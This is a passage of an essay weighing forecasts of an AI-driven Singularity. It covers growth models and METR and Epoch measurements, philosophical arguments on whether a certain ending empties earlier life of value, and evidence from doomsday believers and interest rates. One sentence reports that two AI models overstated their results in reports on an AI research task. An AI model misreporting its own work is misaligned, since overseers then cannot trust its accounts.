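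Nothing physical can become infinite. Training runs take months, chip factories take years to build, and both need electricity. Some experiments can't be sped up by greater intelligence. As AI approached such limits, b would fall below zero and the curve would flatten into one of Kurzweil's S-shapes. The event could still be important. If the limit were a thousand times today's capability, AI would reach it in about 2.8 years with b = 0.5, compared with almost ten years with b = 0.

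In Kurzweil's simplest model, computing power grows exponentially. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. He then let spending on computers grow exponentially too, which makes computing power grow faster than exponentially but keeps it finite at every date.

The history of chips suggests that b would be negative without growing effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining the doubling of chip density took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The smooth line on Kurzweil's graph came from a rapidly growing workforce. An intelligence explosion requires AI to become that workforce, so that research effort grows along with A.

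For that case, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, any number above one corresponds to a positive b. The estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. On these numbers, an explosion is somewhat more likely than not, but the range also includes growth that fades out.

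### Modis on S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that the flattening comes first. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth never stays exponential, because its rate depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. The standard formula is

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Early on, this is almost impossible to distinguish from an exponential. By the time X has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the two differ by 15 per cent, and Modis thought that most people would then see the difference.

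He then estimated how much growth was left. He found that American oil production, transistor counts and world population each began to affect society seriously when they reached 7 to 13 per cent of their eventual ceilings. If the trends in Kurzweil's book were already transforming society, they could grow at most about another fourteenfold. He was not persuaded by Kurzweil's series of S-curves, because small S-curves fit inside a larger one, which also levels off.

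The fourteenfold limit has failed. Computing was already transforming society when Kurzweil published in 2005, and by his figures a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as it did then. Modis defended the limit by analogy with tree seedlings, which are vulnerable to rabbits until they reach a tenth of their full height, but the analogy evidently doesn't hold for computers.

His more specific forecasts also did badly. He expected transistor counts to rise by less than a factor of eight before levelling off. The Intel processor he used as his latest data point had about 3 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100, a different kind of chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent of the population to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years, though he allowed for later growth in Africa,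 China and India. Roughly three-quarters of the world's population is now online. He also expected American economic growth, which was about 2 per cent in 2013, to slow progressively from then on, but it was nearly 3 per cent in both 2023 and 2024.

Modis's complaint about overdue milestones has held up better. He pointed out that if major turning points in history came at an exponentially increasing rate, 2025 alone would contain more of them than the whole twentieth century, and 2025 brought nothing like that. In 2001, Kurzweil similarly predicted a century of progress, at that year's rate, within 25 years, which have now passed. AI has solved long-open problems in mathematics, but most people still live in the same kinds of houses and die of the same diseases as in 2001. Whether that adds up to a century of progress depends on what one counts, and Kurzweil's law cannot be tested very strictly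 without an agreed unit of progress.

Current AI also behaves in a way that a single S-curve does not allow. The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that the best time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. Growth thus rose from about threefold a year to about tenfold. On an S-curve the proportional growth rate only falls, so a shorter doubling time means that a new source of growth has been added, as in Kurzweil's series.

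That source may be temporary. Laboratories have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't increase its share forever. The measurements are also least certain for the longest tasks. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Modis is surely right that the growth will level off eventually, but to rule out the Singularity he would need to show that it will do so before AI reaches the level of a human researcher, and his argument doesn't show this.

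### Thinking faster and thinking better

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, made a different objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Vinge had asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight. Walsh thought it would not, and argued that enthusiasts for the Singularity confuse thinking faster with thinking better. Kurzweil's essay is open to this objection because he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's. Better hardware would explain the extra speed, but he needs a separate argument for the extra intelligence.

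For some problems, though, speed can replace insight. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, and a computer can check every attempt. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99.99 per cent. The dog still fails, because its chance on each attempt is zero. The method also fails when nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one, because the ten or so correct answers are mixed in with nearly 10,000 wrong ones.

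AI in 2026 roughly fits this pattern. It has advanced fastest in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes METR's trials of tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing which research to do next is more like these tasks than like proving a theorem.

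Epoch AI, a research group, tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they already had information about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

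Walsh's distinction therefore still matters, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2016. Computers can check much of the work in AI research, such as making code run faster or finding settings that lower a model's error. AI could speed up that part enormously and leave people to supply the judgement. The overall speedup would then depend on how much of the work needs judgement. If a tenth of it does, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if everything else became instantaneous.

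### Whether AI is already speeding up AI

The equation can be used to calculate a date from a change in speed. For any g and any positive b, the growth rate doubles exactly halfway to infinity. If progress took one year to double in speed, infinity would be one more year away. More generally, if progress becomes k times as fast over T years, the time remaining is T/(k − 1).

In November, METR published an estimate of k for Anthropic, after its staff had spent eleven weeks there interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.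 It also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

If this speed-up built up over one year as the equation describes, with k at 1.9, infinity is about 1.1 years away. Cotra (2026) likewise writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

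Small changes to the estimate move the date by years. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which would put infinity two and a half years away. Its alternative analyses of Anthropic's models went as low as 1.1, which would put it ten years away. A one-time increase in speed would fit the data as well as a compounding increase. If a new way of training models raised the rate once in late 2025, and the rate has been constant since, then g went up, b is still 0, and the equation gives no date. METR thinks things other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

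Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for those who saw it.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Seven weeks later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent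 gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help has replaced other sources of progress that were running out, or if the situation changed in November. But a measured index deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, especially when the speaker has a commercial interest in AI models.

### How far apart the forecasters are

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast for superintelligence earlier this autumn, mostly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He had thought it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would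 produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Both men follow the field closely and know the same public results. They disagree mainly about the question Walsh raised, whether success in mathematics and coding will carry over to work that is harder to check.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to take over every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same achievement, so the 69-year difference means that many respondents had no settled view. The 2047 date was thirteen years earlier than the one from a similar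 survey in 2022. Events since 2023 have overtaken many of these answers, and researchers would probably give earlier dates today.

People's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Wiblin (2026) describes how expected timelines shortened sharply in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of the year until they were longer than before. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster at METR made predictions for 2026 in mid-January and within weeks found those about software engineering "much too conservative". In the latest surprises, progress came earlier than expected, which is a reason to take the short forecasts seriously. But a forecast that moves by several years after a few months of news is too unstable to justify planning around a single year.

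This evidence makes it quite likely that AI will surpass human researchers within the next few decades if development continues, with a real chance that it happens before 2030. It doesn't favour 2045 over 2032 or 2060. Kurzweil based his date on a threshold that he has since lowered by a factor of a million, and his hope of living to see the Singularity may also have biased him towards that date.

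No trend can establish that the Singularity is certain, and Kurzweil himself stops short of certainty when he explains what drives the trend. In 2001 he called the emergence of superhuman computers "inevitable", but he also wrote that every point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition". To stop the progression, he wrote, people would have to repeal capitalism and every trace of economic competition. He clearly meant that nobody would do this, but his forecast still depends on competition continuing. He is less certain about how the transition will turn out. In his 2024 book he wrote that if people fail to meet its challenges, "our very survival is in question". MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that he said in a talk that year that people are "not doomed to fail" to control the risks.

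## Does a certain ending empty the years before it? From Cicero's patient to Scheffler's doomed world

Suppose that Kurzweil's date were certain, and that the Singularity would undo or surpass everything people did before it. If it undid everything, the earlier years would, almost by definition, have no lasting significance. But Alex, who gave up his job and his running, drew a stronger conclusion, that what doesn't last isn't worth doing. Step 4 needs this stronger conclusion because it leaves only two acts worth choosing. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning since antiquity, usually with an illness or a bomb as the example instead of the Singularity.

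### Cicero's patient

The Roman statesman Cicero, in *de Fato* (44 BC, English edition 1914), describes an argument about a sick man. If he is fated to recover, he will recover with or without medicine. If he is fated not to recover, medicine won't save him. So calling a doctor is useless either way. Philosophers call this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would stay idle for life. Cicero adds that the argument is no stronger or weaker if we drop the word "fate" and say only that "you will recover" has been true from all eternity.

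Chrysippus, a Stoic who believed in fate himself, rejected the argument because it fails to distinguish two kinds of fated event. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife, and Milo can't be fated to compete at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Here the outcome and the acts that produce it are fated together, or "confatal". Recovery is usually like this. If a patient is fated to recover because of a doctor's treatment, he is also fated to call the doctor, and it is false that he will recover whether or not he calls one.

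The sceptic Carneades was not satisfied, and argued that if prior causes settle everything, nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, prior causes do not settle everything. This is an argument against fate, but it does not justify the patient's idleness, because medicine would still be what cures a patient with no free will. Carneades also held that Apollo could not foretell an event unless nature already contained causes that made it certain. By that standard, even a god could not date the Singularity if it depends on free decisions that nobody has made yet.

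The Singularity looks confatal, since it can't happen unless people build the machines. Step 1 treats it as fixed whatever people do, like the day of Socrates's death. It could be either, depending on whose actions one has in mind. The date depends on what engineers, investors and governments do between them, but probably not on what any one schoolteacher does, so for her it is as fixed as the day of Socrates's death was for him.

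Even then, the only acts a fixed date makes pointless are those meant to change it. If the day of Socrates' death is fixed, he has no reason to look for a way to escape it. But he still has the rest of the day, which according to Plato he spent discussing philosophy with his friends.

### Dummett's air raid

In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), Michael Dummett recalled that the same reasoning was popular in London during the bombing. The siren sounds and a man sets off for the shelter. A fatalist tells him that either a bomb is going to kill him or it isn't. If it is, his precautions will fail, and if it isn't, they are unnecessary, so there is no point in taking any.

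One way to escape the fatalist's argument is to reject its opening claim. Cicero reports that Epicurus did this by denying that every statement about the future is already true or false. Dummett thought this reply fails, because the fatalist can restart the argument by saying that "you will be killed" will either *become* true or become false.

He located the mistake in the part about surviving. The fatalist infers from "you will not be killed" that "if you take no precautions, you will not be killed", and from that he infers that precautions would have no effect. The first inference is correct on one common use of "if" in logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever B is true. But on that use it is also true whenever A is false. So for a man who is going to the shelter, "if you take no precautions, you will be killed" can be true as well. Since the two sentences are compatible, the fatalist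 can't use one of them to show that the shelter is useless, and the precautions may be what saves the man.

Suppose a raid kills 10 of every 1,000 people who stay in bed, but only 1 of every 1,000 who go to a shelter. If 1,000 people take shelter, 999 survive. "You will not be killed" was true of all 999 all along, but about nine of them survived only because they went to the shelter.

Fatalism is right about one narrow case. If an event is equally likely whether or not you act, acting is useless for affecting that event. The man in London could not stop the bombers, so he had no reason to try, but he could still affect whether he died in the raid. Similarly, if nobody can stop the Singularity, it is pointless to try, which rules out one of the two acts in step 4. It doesn't rule out treating a patient, because the treatment changes the patient's chances whatever happens in 2045.

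In his paper on whether people can affect the past, Dummett distinguishes two ways of knowing the future, which are predicting it from causal laws and intending to bring it about. A person who has good grounds for predicting that something won't happen can't consistently think that he could make it happen. But a person who knows it won't happen only because he intends to prevent it can change his mind, and then he no longer knows it. The engineer who told Teslo that "we cannot stop at this point" was building the technology himself, so his prediction was partly an intention, and he could have given up his own share of it.

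### Nagel's million years

The idle argument is about whether an act makes any difference to what happens. Someone could accept that it does and still feel that the act is pointless, because its effects will eventually disappear. In *The Absurd*, Thomas Nagel (1971) considered the common remark that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He replied that, by the same reasoning, nothing about the world a million years from now matters today, including the fact that our actions won't matter then.

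By this reasoning, if a future superintelligence won't care about the people of 2026, they don't need to care about its indifference. The symmetry isn't quite compelling, though, because people care about great-grandchildren who may never think of them. A later time can matter to us even if we don't matter to anyone in it. Nagel had a better argument. Something has to matter at some time before it can go on mattering. If mattering now doesn't make what we do worthwhile, he asked, how would it help if it still mattered in a million years?

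He also denied that every activity has to serve some later one. Nobody needs a further purpose to take aspirin for a headache, to see the work of a painter they admire, or to stop a child from touching a hot stove. If every reason needed a further one, no chain of reasons could ever be complete, even in an infinitely long history. If a child burns a hand in 2044, nothing that happens in 2045 can make that pain unimportant.

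The essay *Permanent Value* responds to temporal nihilism, a view that is harder to answer. Temporal nihilists usually complain that our lives make no permanent difference to the world, and the standard response is that something can be valuable without making one. A stronger version of the complaint is that value itself doesn't last, so whatever meaning people acquire while alive vanishes when they die. But even if it does vanish, something that was valuable for twenty years was still valuable for those twenty years. The nihilist needs a reason to count only what is permanent, and Nagel's question makes that reason hard to find, because extra years don't give worth to something that has none.

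Nagel did think that life is absurd. People take their lives seriously, and they keep doing so even when they step back and see that they have no final justification for it. He thought this called for irony more than despair. If he is right, the absurdity doesn't depend on life being short, so Alex could have had his doubts about flossing without ever hearing of AI, and an immortal could have the same doubts.

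### Scheffler's doomed world

In Nagel's examples, the benefits all come immediately. But a researcher looking for a cure for cancer may not expect to live to see it, so her reasons depend on what happens to other people later. In *The Afterlife*, a pair of lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) asked what would happen to such reasons if there were no later people.

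Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that most of us would feel "profound dismay" and lose interest in many of the things we now do. Some of the dismay would be for the people we love, who would die early. To remove that source of dismay, he turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years but everyone alive can still live out a natural life. Yet James imagines such widespread apathy that the government opens porn shops to keep people interested in sex.

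Scheffler uses "the afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after one's own death. He conjectures that without it, people would see less reason to pursue many of their projects, would care less how those projects went, and would doubt that they were worthwhile. Knowing that we ourselves will die doesn't have the same effect. A cancer researcher works cheerfully toward a cure that may come after her death, but she probably wouldn't if everyone else were about to die too. Scheffler concludes that, in this one respect, the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own.

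A project is especially vulnerable if success may be a long way off, or if its value comes from benefiting many people over a long time. Cancer research is vulnerable for both reasons. Scheffler also lists much other scientific research, political activism, institutional reform, new buildings and infrastructure, and environmental protection. People working to preserve a tradition or a nation would find that their efforts were bound to fail, and few people would want to have children with the asteroid on its way. He is less sure about art and scholarship, which often have an imagined future audience. He even wonders about novels and good meals, because our idea of a good life may assume that such a life has a place in a continuing human history.

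He thinks other things would keep their value. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship probably would too, though friends often share interests that might lose their appeal. A move in a game, such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly board, never had any importance outside the game, so the end of humanity wouldn't make it any less important. But people may enjoy games as a rest from things that matter, and if few things mattered, they would have little to rest from.

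This is the strongest support for step 3, but it is less direct than it looks because the thought experiments concern our attitudes. Scheffler distinguishes these from the claim that things actually lose their value if nobody comes after us. He thinks most of us accept that claim too, since we would not expect a drug that made us falsely believe in humanity's survival to make our projects worthwhile again. But he allows that most of us could be wrong. He finds it implausible that cancer research would keep its value in a doomed world, but he is unsure about a historian's planned research on Bulgarian military history.

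Step 3 is a claim about value, so predicting that people would despair is not enough to support it. Even that prediction rests mainly on imagination. How people behaved when they really believed the end would come on a particular date is better evidence than a novel.

### The replies

Susan Wolf, whose reply appears in the book, asked how people *ought* to react. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, she accepted that the news would be unsettling at first but saw no good reason for people not to "snap out of it" eventually. They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

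Wolf and Scheffler disagree about Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after Alvy's natural death. Wolf thinks he would still have time and reason to do some useful homework. The answer surely depends on the homework, since learning to read would give Alvy decades of pleasure, but a first step toward a cure that is a century away would help nobody.

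Harry Frankfurt, in reply, defends whatever people value for its own sake. He wrote that painting a marvellous picture can be enormously satisfying even if doomsday is thirty days away and nobody will be there to admire it afterwards. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, answers that valuing a thing is different from being willing to do the work of making it. He imagines Frankfurt on a desert island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will swallow the island shortly after his death. Altshuler suspects that most people in that position would not write philosophy, however valuable they thought it was. Even if he is right, a lack of motivation doesn't make the work worthless. The desert island also removes the living audience that, as Altshuler recognises, Frankfurt's artist still has.

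Altshuler has a better objection to the comparison between one's own death and everyone else's. People know they will die when they choose their projects, so they choose ones that others can finish, and death doesn't upset those projects. A fair comparison would be with immortals who suddenly learned that they were mortal. Many of their plans would collapse too, so some of the damage in a doomed world would come from having made plans for a different one. Altshuler points out that in the infertile world, protecting the African rhino from humans would become more attractive, because the work would eventually be finished. Scheffler anticipates the objection and replies that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start, though neither he nor Altshuler has any evidence about such people.

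Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, compared Scheffler's picture to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with money from later ones. If each generation's activities got all their value from the next generation, the last generation's would have none. The generation before it would then have nothing to draw on, and so on back to us. Because humanity will end some day, nothing would ever have had any value on this view. Scheffler's claim is weaker, since he makes exceptions for friendship and the relief of pain. But he doesn't have a good explanation for why a distant end is harmless when a near one isn't. He suggests only that people don't know how to fit billions of years into their ordinary judgements. If the value of what we do did depend on an endless future, it would be missing with or without the Singularity.

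### Three kinds of ending

In both of Scheffler's cases, nobody is left. The Singularity might have that result, but it might also leave people alive but surpassed, or produce successors who carry on what people began. These endings would affect the same activity very differently.

| | Everyone dies | People live on, surpassed | Successors carry projects on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research due to succeed after the date** | Worthless, except as a pleasure | Probably redundant | May give successors a start |
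| **A cure ready before the date** | Helps people until the end | Helps people until a better cure arrives | Helps people, and successors may improve it |
| **An institution built to last centuries** | Useful only until the end | Useful if people still need it | May keep most of its point |
| **Friendship and relief of pain** | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| **Games** | Worthwhile if people can still enjoy them | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

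Scheffler's argument applies with most force if everyone dies. That situation is in one way worse than his, because people would also lose the rest of their own lives. Even so, a long-term project may keep some of its value. Suppose a reform takes ten years to achieve and would then help people for fifty. If everyone dies in twenty years, it helps them for ten, a fifth of the time hoped for. If that ending has a 20 per cent chance and the reform otherwise works as planned, its expected benefit is 42 years out of 50. The prospect of extinction is terrible, but at those odds it is a poor reason to abandon the reform. Nagel's examples hold even if extinction is certain, because a five-year-old who will die at twenty-five still benefits for twenty years from not having burned a hand.

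If people survive but machines surpass them, the cancer researcher's goal is no longer hopeless. Machines achieve it for her, so she loses her part in it. Alex reasons partly in this way about anti-ageing drugs, and he repeats the mistake of Cicero's patient. Even if AI will develop such drugs whether or not he works, a patient who dies in 2035 can't benefit from a drug that arrives in 2037. Suppose his drug would save 10,000 people a year and be ready three years before the better one. His work would then save 30,000 people who would otherwise die before the better drug arrived. If his drug could not be ready first, he is right that it would be redundant, and he should probably work on something else.

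Scheffler's argument applies much less to this ending, because there would still be people to benefit from hospitals and schools and to read old books. Traditions are more exposed, since people might stop caring about them, but that can happen without a Singularity. Many people would lose the sense that others need their work. Chess players have coped for decades with computers that play far better than they do, and they still enjoy the game and have an audience. It is less clear that a whole life could be like that. If games are partly a rest from more important things, as Scheffler suggests, a world in which every human activity was a kind of game might be rather tiring.

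Scheffler discussed the remaining ending only in a footnote. He imagined that humans disappear and a new species of nonhuman persons appears, perhaps one that shares our values and continues our traditions. He thought this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubted it would seem as good as our own survival. Long projects could continue after this ending, since a researcher who can pass her work to a human successor could also pass it to an artificial one. The idle argument fails completely here, because nobody can carry on a project that nobody began. Whether the successors would want to carry it on may depend on decisions people make beforehand.

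Nagel's essay gives a reason to doubt that such successors would give human history its point. He imagined learning that other creatures had bred the human race for food. Our lives would then serve a larger purpose, but it is not clear how that would make them meaningful to *us*. Likewise, for people to find meaning in having been useful to a superintelligence, they would need to understand what it was doing and see some value in it themselves.

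Scheffler also offers a choice that is awkward for anyone whose only aim is to be alive on the date. You can die sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, or live longer as the only human being on earth. He says his aversion to death is as strong as anyone's, but that he would not hesitate to die sooner.

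## Believers in a dated end and what they did with money and time

Scheffler had to guess how people would behave if they knew the world was about to end, but in 2011 some Americans believed it was. Harold Camping, a radio preacher in Oakland, California, had calculated from the Bible that God would take believers up to heaven on 21 May, in what Christians call the Rapture. Everyone else would suffer until the world ended on 21 October.

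Economists Ned Augenblick, Jesse Cunha, Ernesto Dal Bó and Justin Rao used the prophecy to measure how firmly Camping's followers believed it. Shortly before 21 May, they asked roughly two dozen followers to choose between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, after the predicted Rapture. They offered the same choices to a similar number of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but set no date. The Adventists mostly agreed to wait for a modestly larger payment. Almost all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when the later payment was $500.

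People lose no money by telling an interviewer that the world is ending, so the economists tested whether followers would keep the belief when it meant giving up money. They offered followers a choice between a small sum now and a larger sum after the predicted end. Raising the later sum, even to $500, made almost no difference. A patient person who trusted the economists to pay would wait for the $500 if they saw more than a 1 per cent chance of being able to spend it. By that measure, followers who took the smaller sum were at least 99 per cent sure they would never be able to spend the $500.

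The study was small, and its participants were volunteers. Some followers may have taken the $5 to show their faith, and giving up $500 is much easier than giving up a house. They may also have doubted that strangers would come back with the money, but the Adventists had the same reason for doubt, and most of them waited.

The time after the date lost its value for the followers, but they still had a use for $5 in the weeks that remained. If those weeks had become worthless too, they would have had no reason to prefer either sum. The result therefore doesn't support step 3 of the argument, which says that the years before the Singularity have no lasting significance. However, the choice shows only that a dollar after the date was worth less than a hundredth of a dollar before it. The remaining weeks could also have lost some of their value without the experiment detecting it.

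For at least one couple, those weeks seem to have gained value. Joel and Adrienne Martinez told NPR in May 2011 that they had left their jobs in New York and moved to Orlando, where they handed out religious tracts and spent time with their two-year-old daughter. Adrienne had once planned to go to medical school. She gave that up but kept her time with her family, which fits what Scheffler thought: long projects would lose their point in a doomed world, but close relationships would not. The couple had also budgeted their savings to run out on 21 May, with a second child due in June. If they kept to the budget, they had no money left the next day.

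Yudkowsky made a similar trade over AI in 2017. The economist Bryan Caplan gave him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, plus inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. That is about 5.5 per cent interest a year above inflation. If he could have borrowed elsewhere at 2 per cent above inflation, the deal makes financial sense for him only if he thinks the chance of AI ending the world by then is above about 35 per cent. That is a high probability, but Camping's followers implied a higher one when they turned down a hundredfold return over four weeks.

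### Why doom and riches should both discourage saving

Few people make bets like this, but almost everyone decides how much to save. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. People should save less or borrow more if they expect to be dead, because they won't be able to use the savings, or if they expect to be rich, because an extra dollar will mean less to them in the future than it does now. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract lenders, which raises the real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

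Economists express this with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of death and g is the expected growth of consumption. The curvature, γ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, another dollar is worth half as much to a person when their consumption doubles.

If impatience is 1 per cent, γ is 1, growth is 1 per cent and nobody expects extinction, the real interest rate is 2 per cent. If everyone expects AI to raise growth to 30 per cent, the interest rate rises to 31 per cent. If growth stays at 1 per cent but everyone expects a 5 per cent risk of extinction each year, the interest rate is 7 per cent.

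Those rates apply only if everyone agrees on the forecast and is sure of it. If investors think a boom is only possible, rates rise much less. Suppose they see a 10 per cent chance of a decade of 30 per cent growth, and otherwise expect 1 per cent. The ten-year rate is then only about 3 per cent, not the 4.9 per cent that the rule gives for their average expected growth of 3.9 per cent. The rate is lower because a ten-year bond pays out in both cases, and investors value it almost entirely for the case in which they have *not* become rich. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within the decade gives almost the same rate. A rate of 3 per cent could therefore reflect a rather alarming forecast, or it could have nothing to do with AI.

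### How good the evidence for the rule is

Chow and colleagues compared interest rates with professional forecasts of growth in many countries. In countries whose governments sell inflation-protected bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a ten-year real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where they had to estimate real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from nominal rates, the increase was only 0.19 points, and expected growth explained about 1 per cent of the variation. They attribute some of the difference to noisy measurements, which is plausible because many of the added countries have less reliable bonds.

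The main difficulty is that they want to predict a jump from 1 per cent growth to 30, and nothing in their data resembles it. They dropped cases in which forecast growth moved by more than half a point between two surveys, though including those cases did not change the direction of the result.

There is better evidence that people plan less for the future when they expect to have less of it. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and lengthened lives, people saved more and spent more on education. In the United States, a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about sixty years, found that people who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Like Adrienne Martinez, they gave up something whose benefits would come mostly later. But one person's illness leaves everyone else's future intact, so such studies can't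 show how people respond when they expect everyone to die.

The case about riches is more doubtful. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar loses value if growth means only more of what people already have. But growth also brings new goods, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that these could keep extra money valuable however rich people become. For example, someone who expects a drug in 2040 that restores their youth has a strong reason to save for it.

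People may also save more because they fear being left behind. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before AI arrives because wealth will bring them advantages afterwards. They accept lower productive returns on capital in order to own it. Lenders give up the chance to own that capital, so they demand higher interest. Rates in this model rise even though people are saving more, so a high rate doesn't prove that anyone has stopped saving. The researchers who told Sun that they feared joining a "permanent underclass" would fit this model better than the Ramsey rule.

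A later model by Maresca gives the opposite result for interest rates. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. This can happen when the gains from AI go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Everyone else expects to do worse, and their demand for safe savings pushes the safe rate down.

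### What interest rates did

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument on a forum, thirty- to fifty-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. AI's progress since then makes the second explanation seem more plausible.

The American ten-year real rate has also risen. It was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022 and, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026), 2.95 per cent by early December 2026. That is close to the 3 per cent in the example with a one-in-ten chance of a boom or extinction. But the same rate was above 4 per cent in early 2000, when hardly any investors expected either.

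The rise also has more ordinary explanations. In August, Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk*, linked it to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. According to a Chinese account, 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had already sold nearly $220 billion of bonds that year, about twice as much as in all of 2025, and the American government was heading for a deficit of about $1.9 trillion. If these explanations are right, rates rose because borrowers wanted more money, and savers may not have changed their plans.

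The economist Robin Brooks doubts that AI had much to do with high long-term yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks points to a week in November when AI shares fell sharply because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. If the AI build-out had been holding up long-term yields, they should have fallen too, but they barely moved. Brooks concludes that lenders are worried about government debt. One week is a short test, though, and investors could expect fewer data centres next year without changing what they expect over the next thirty years.

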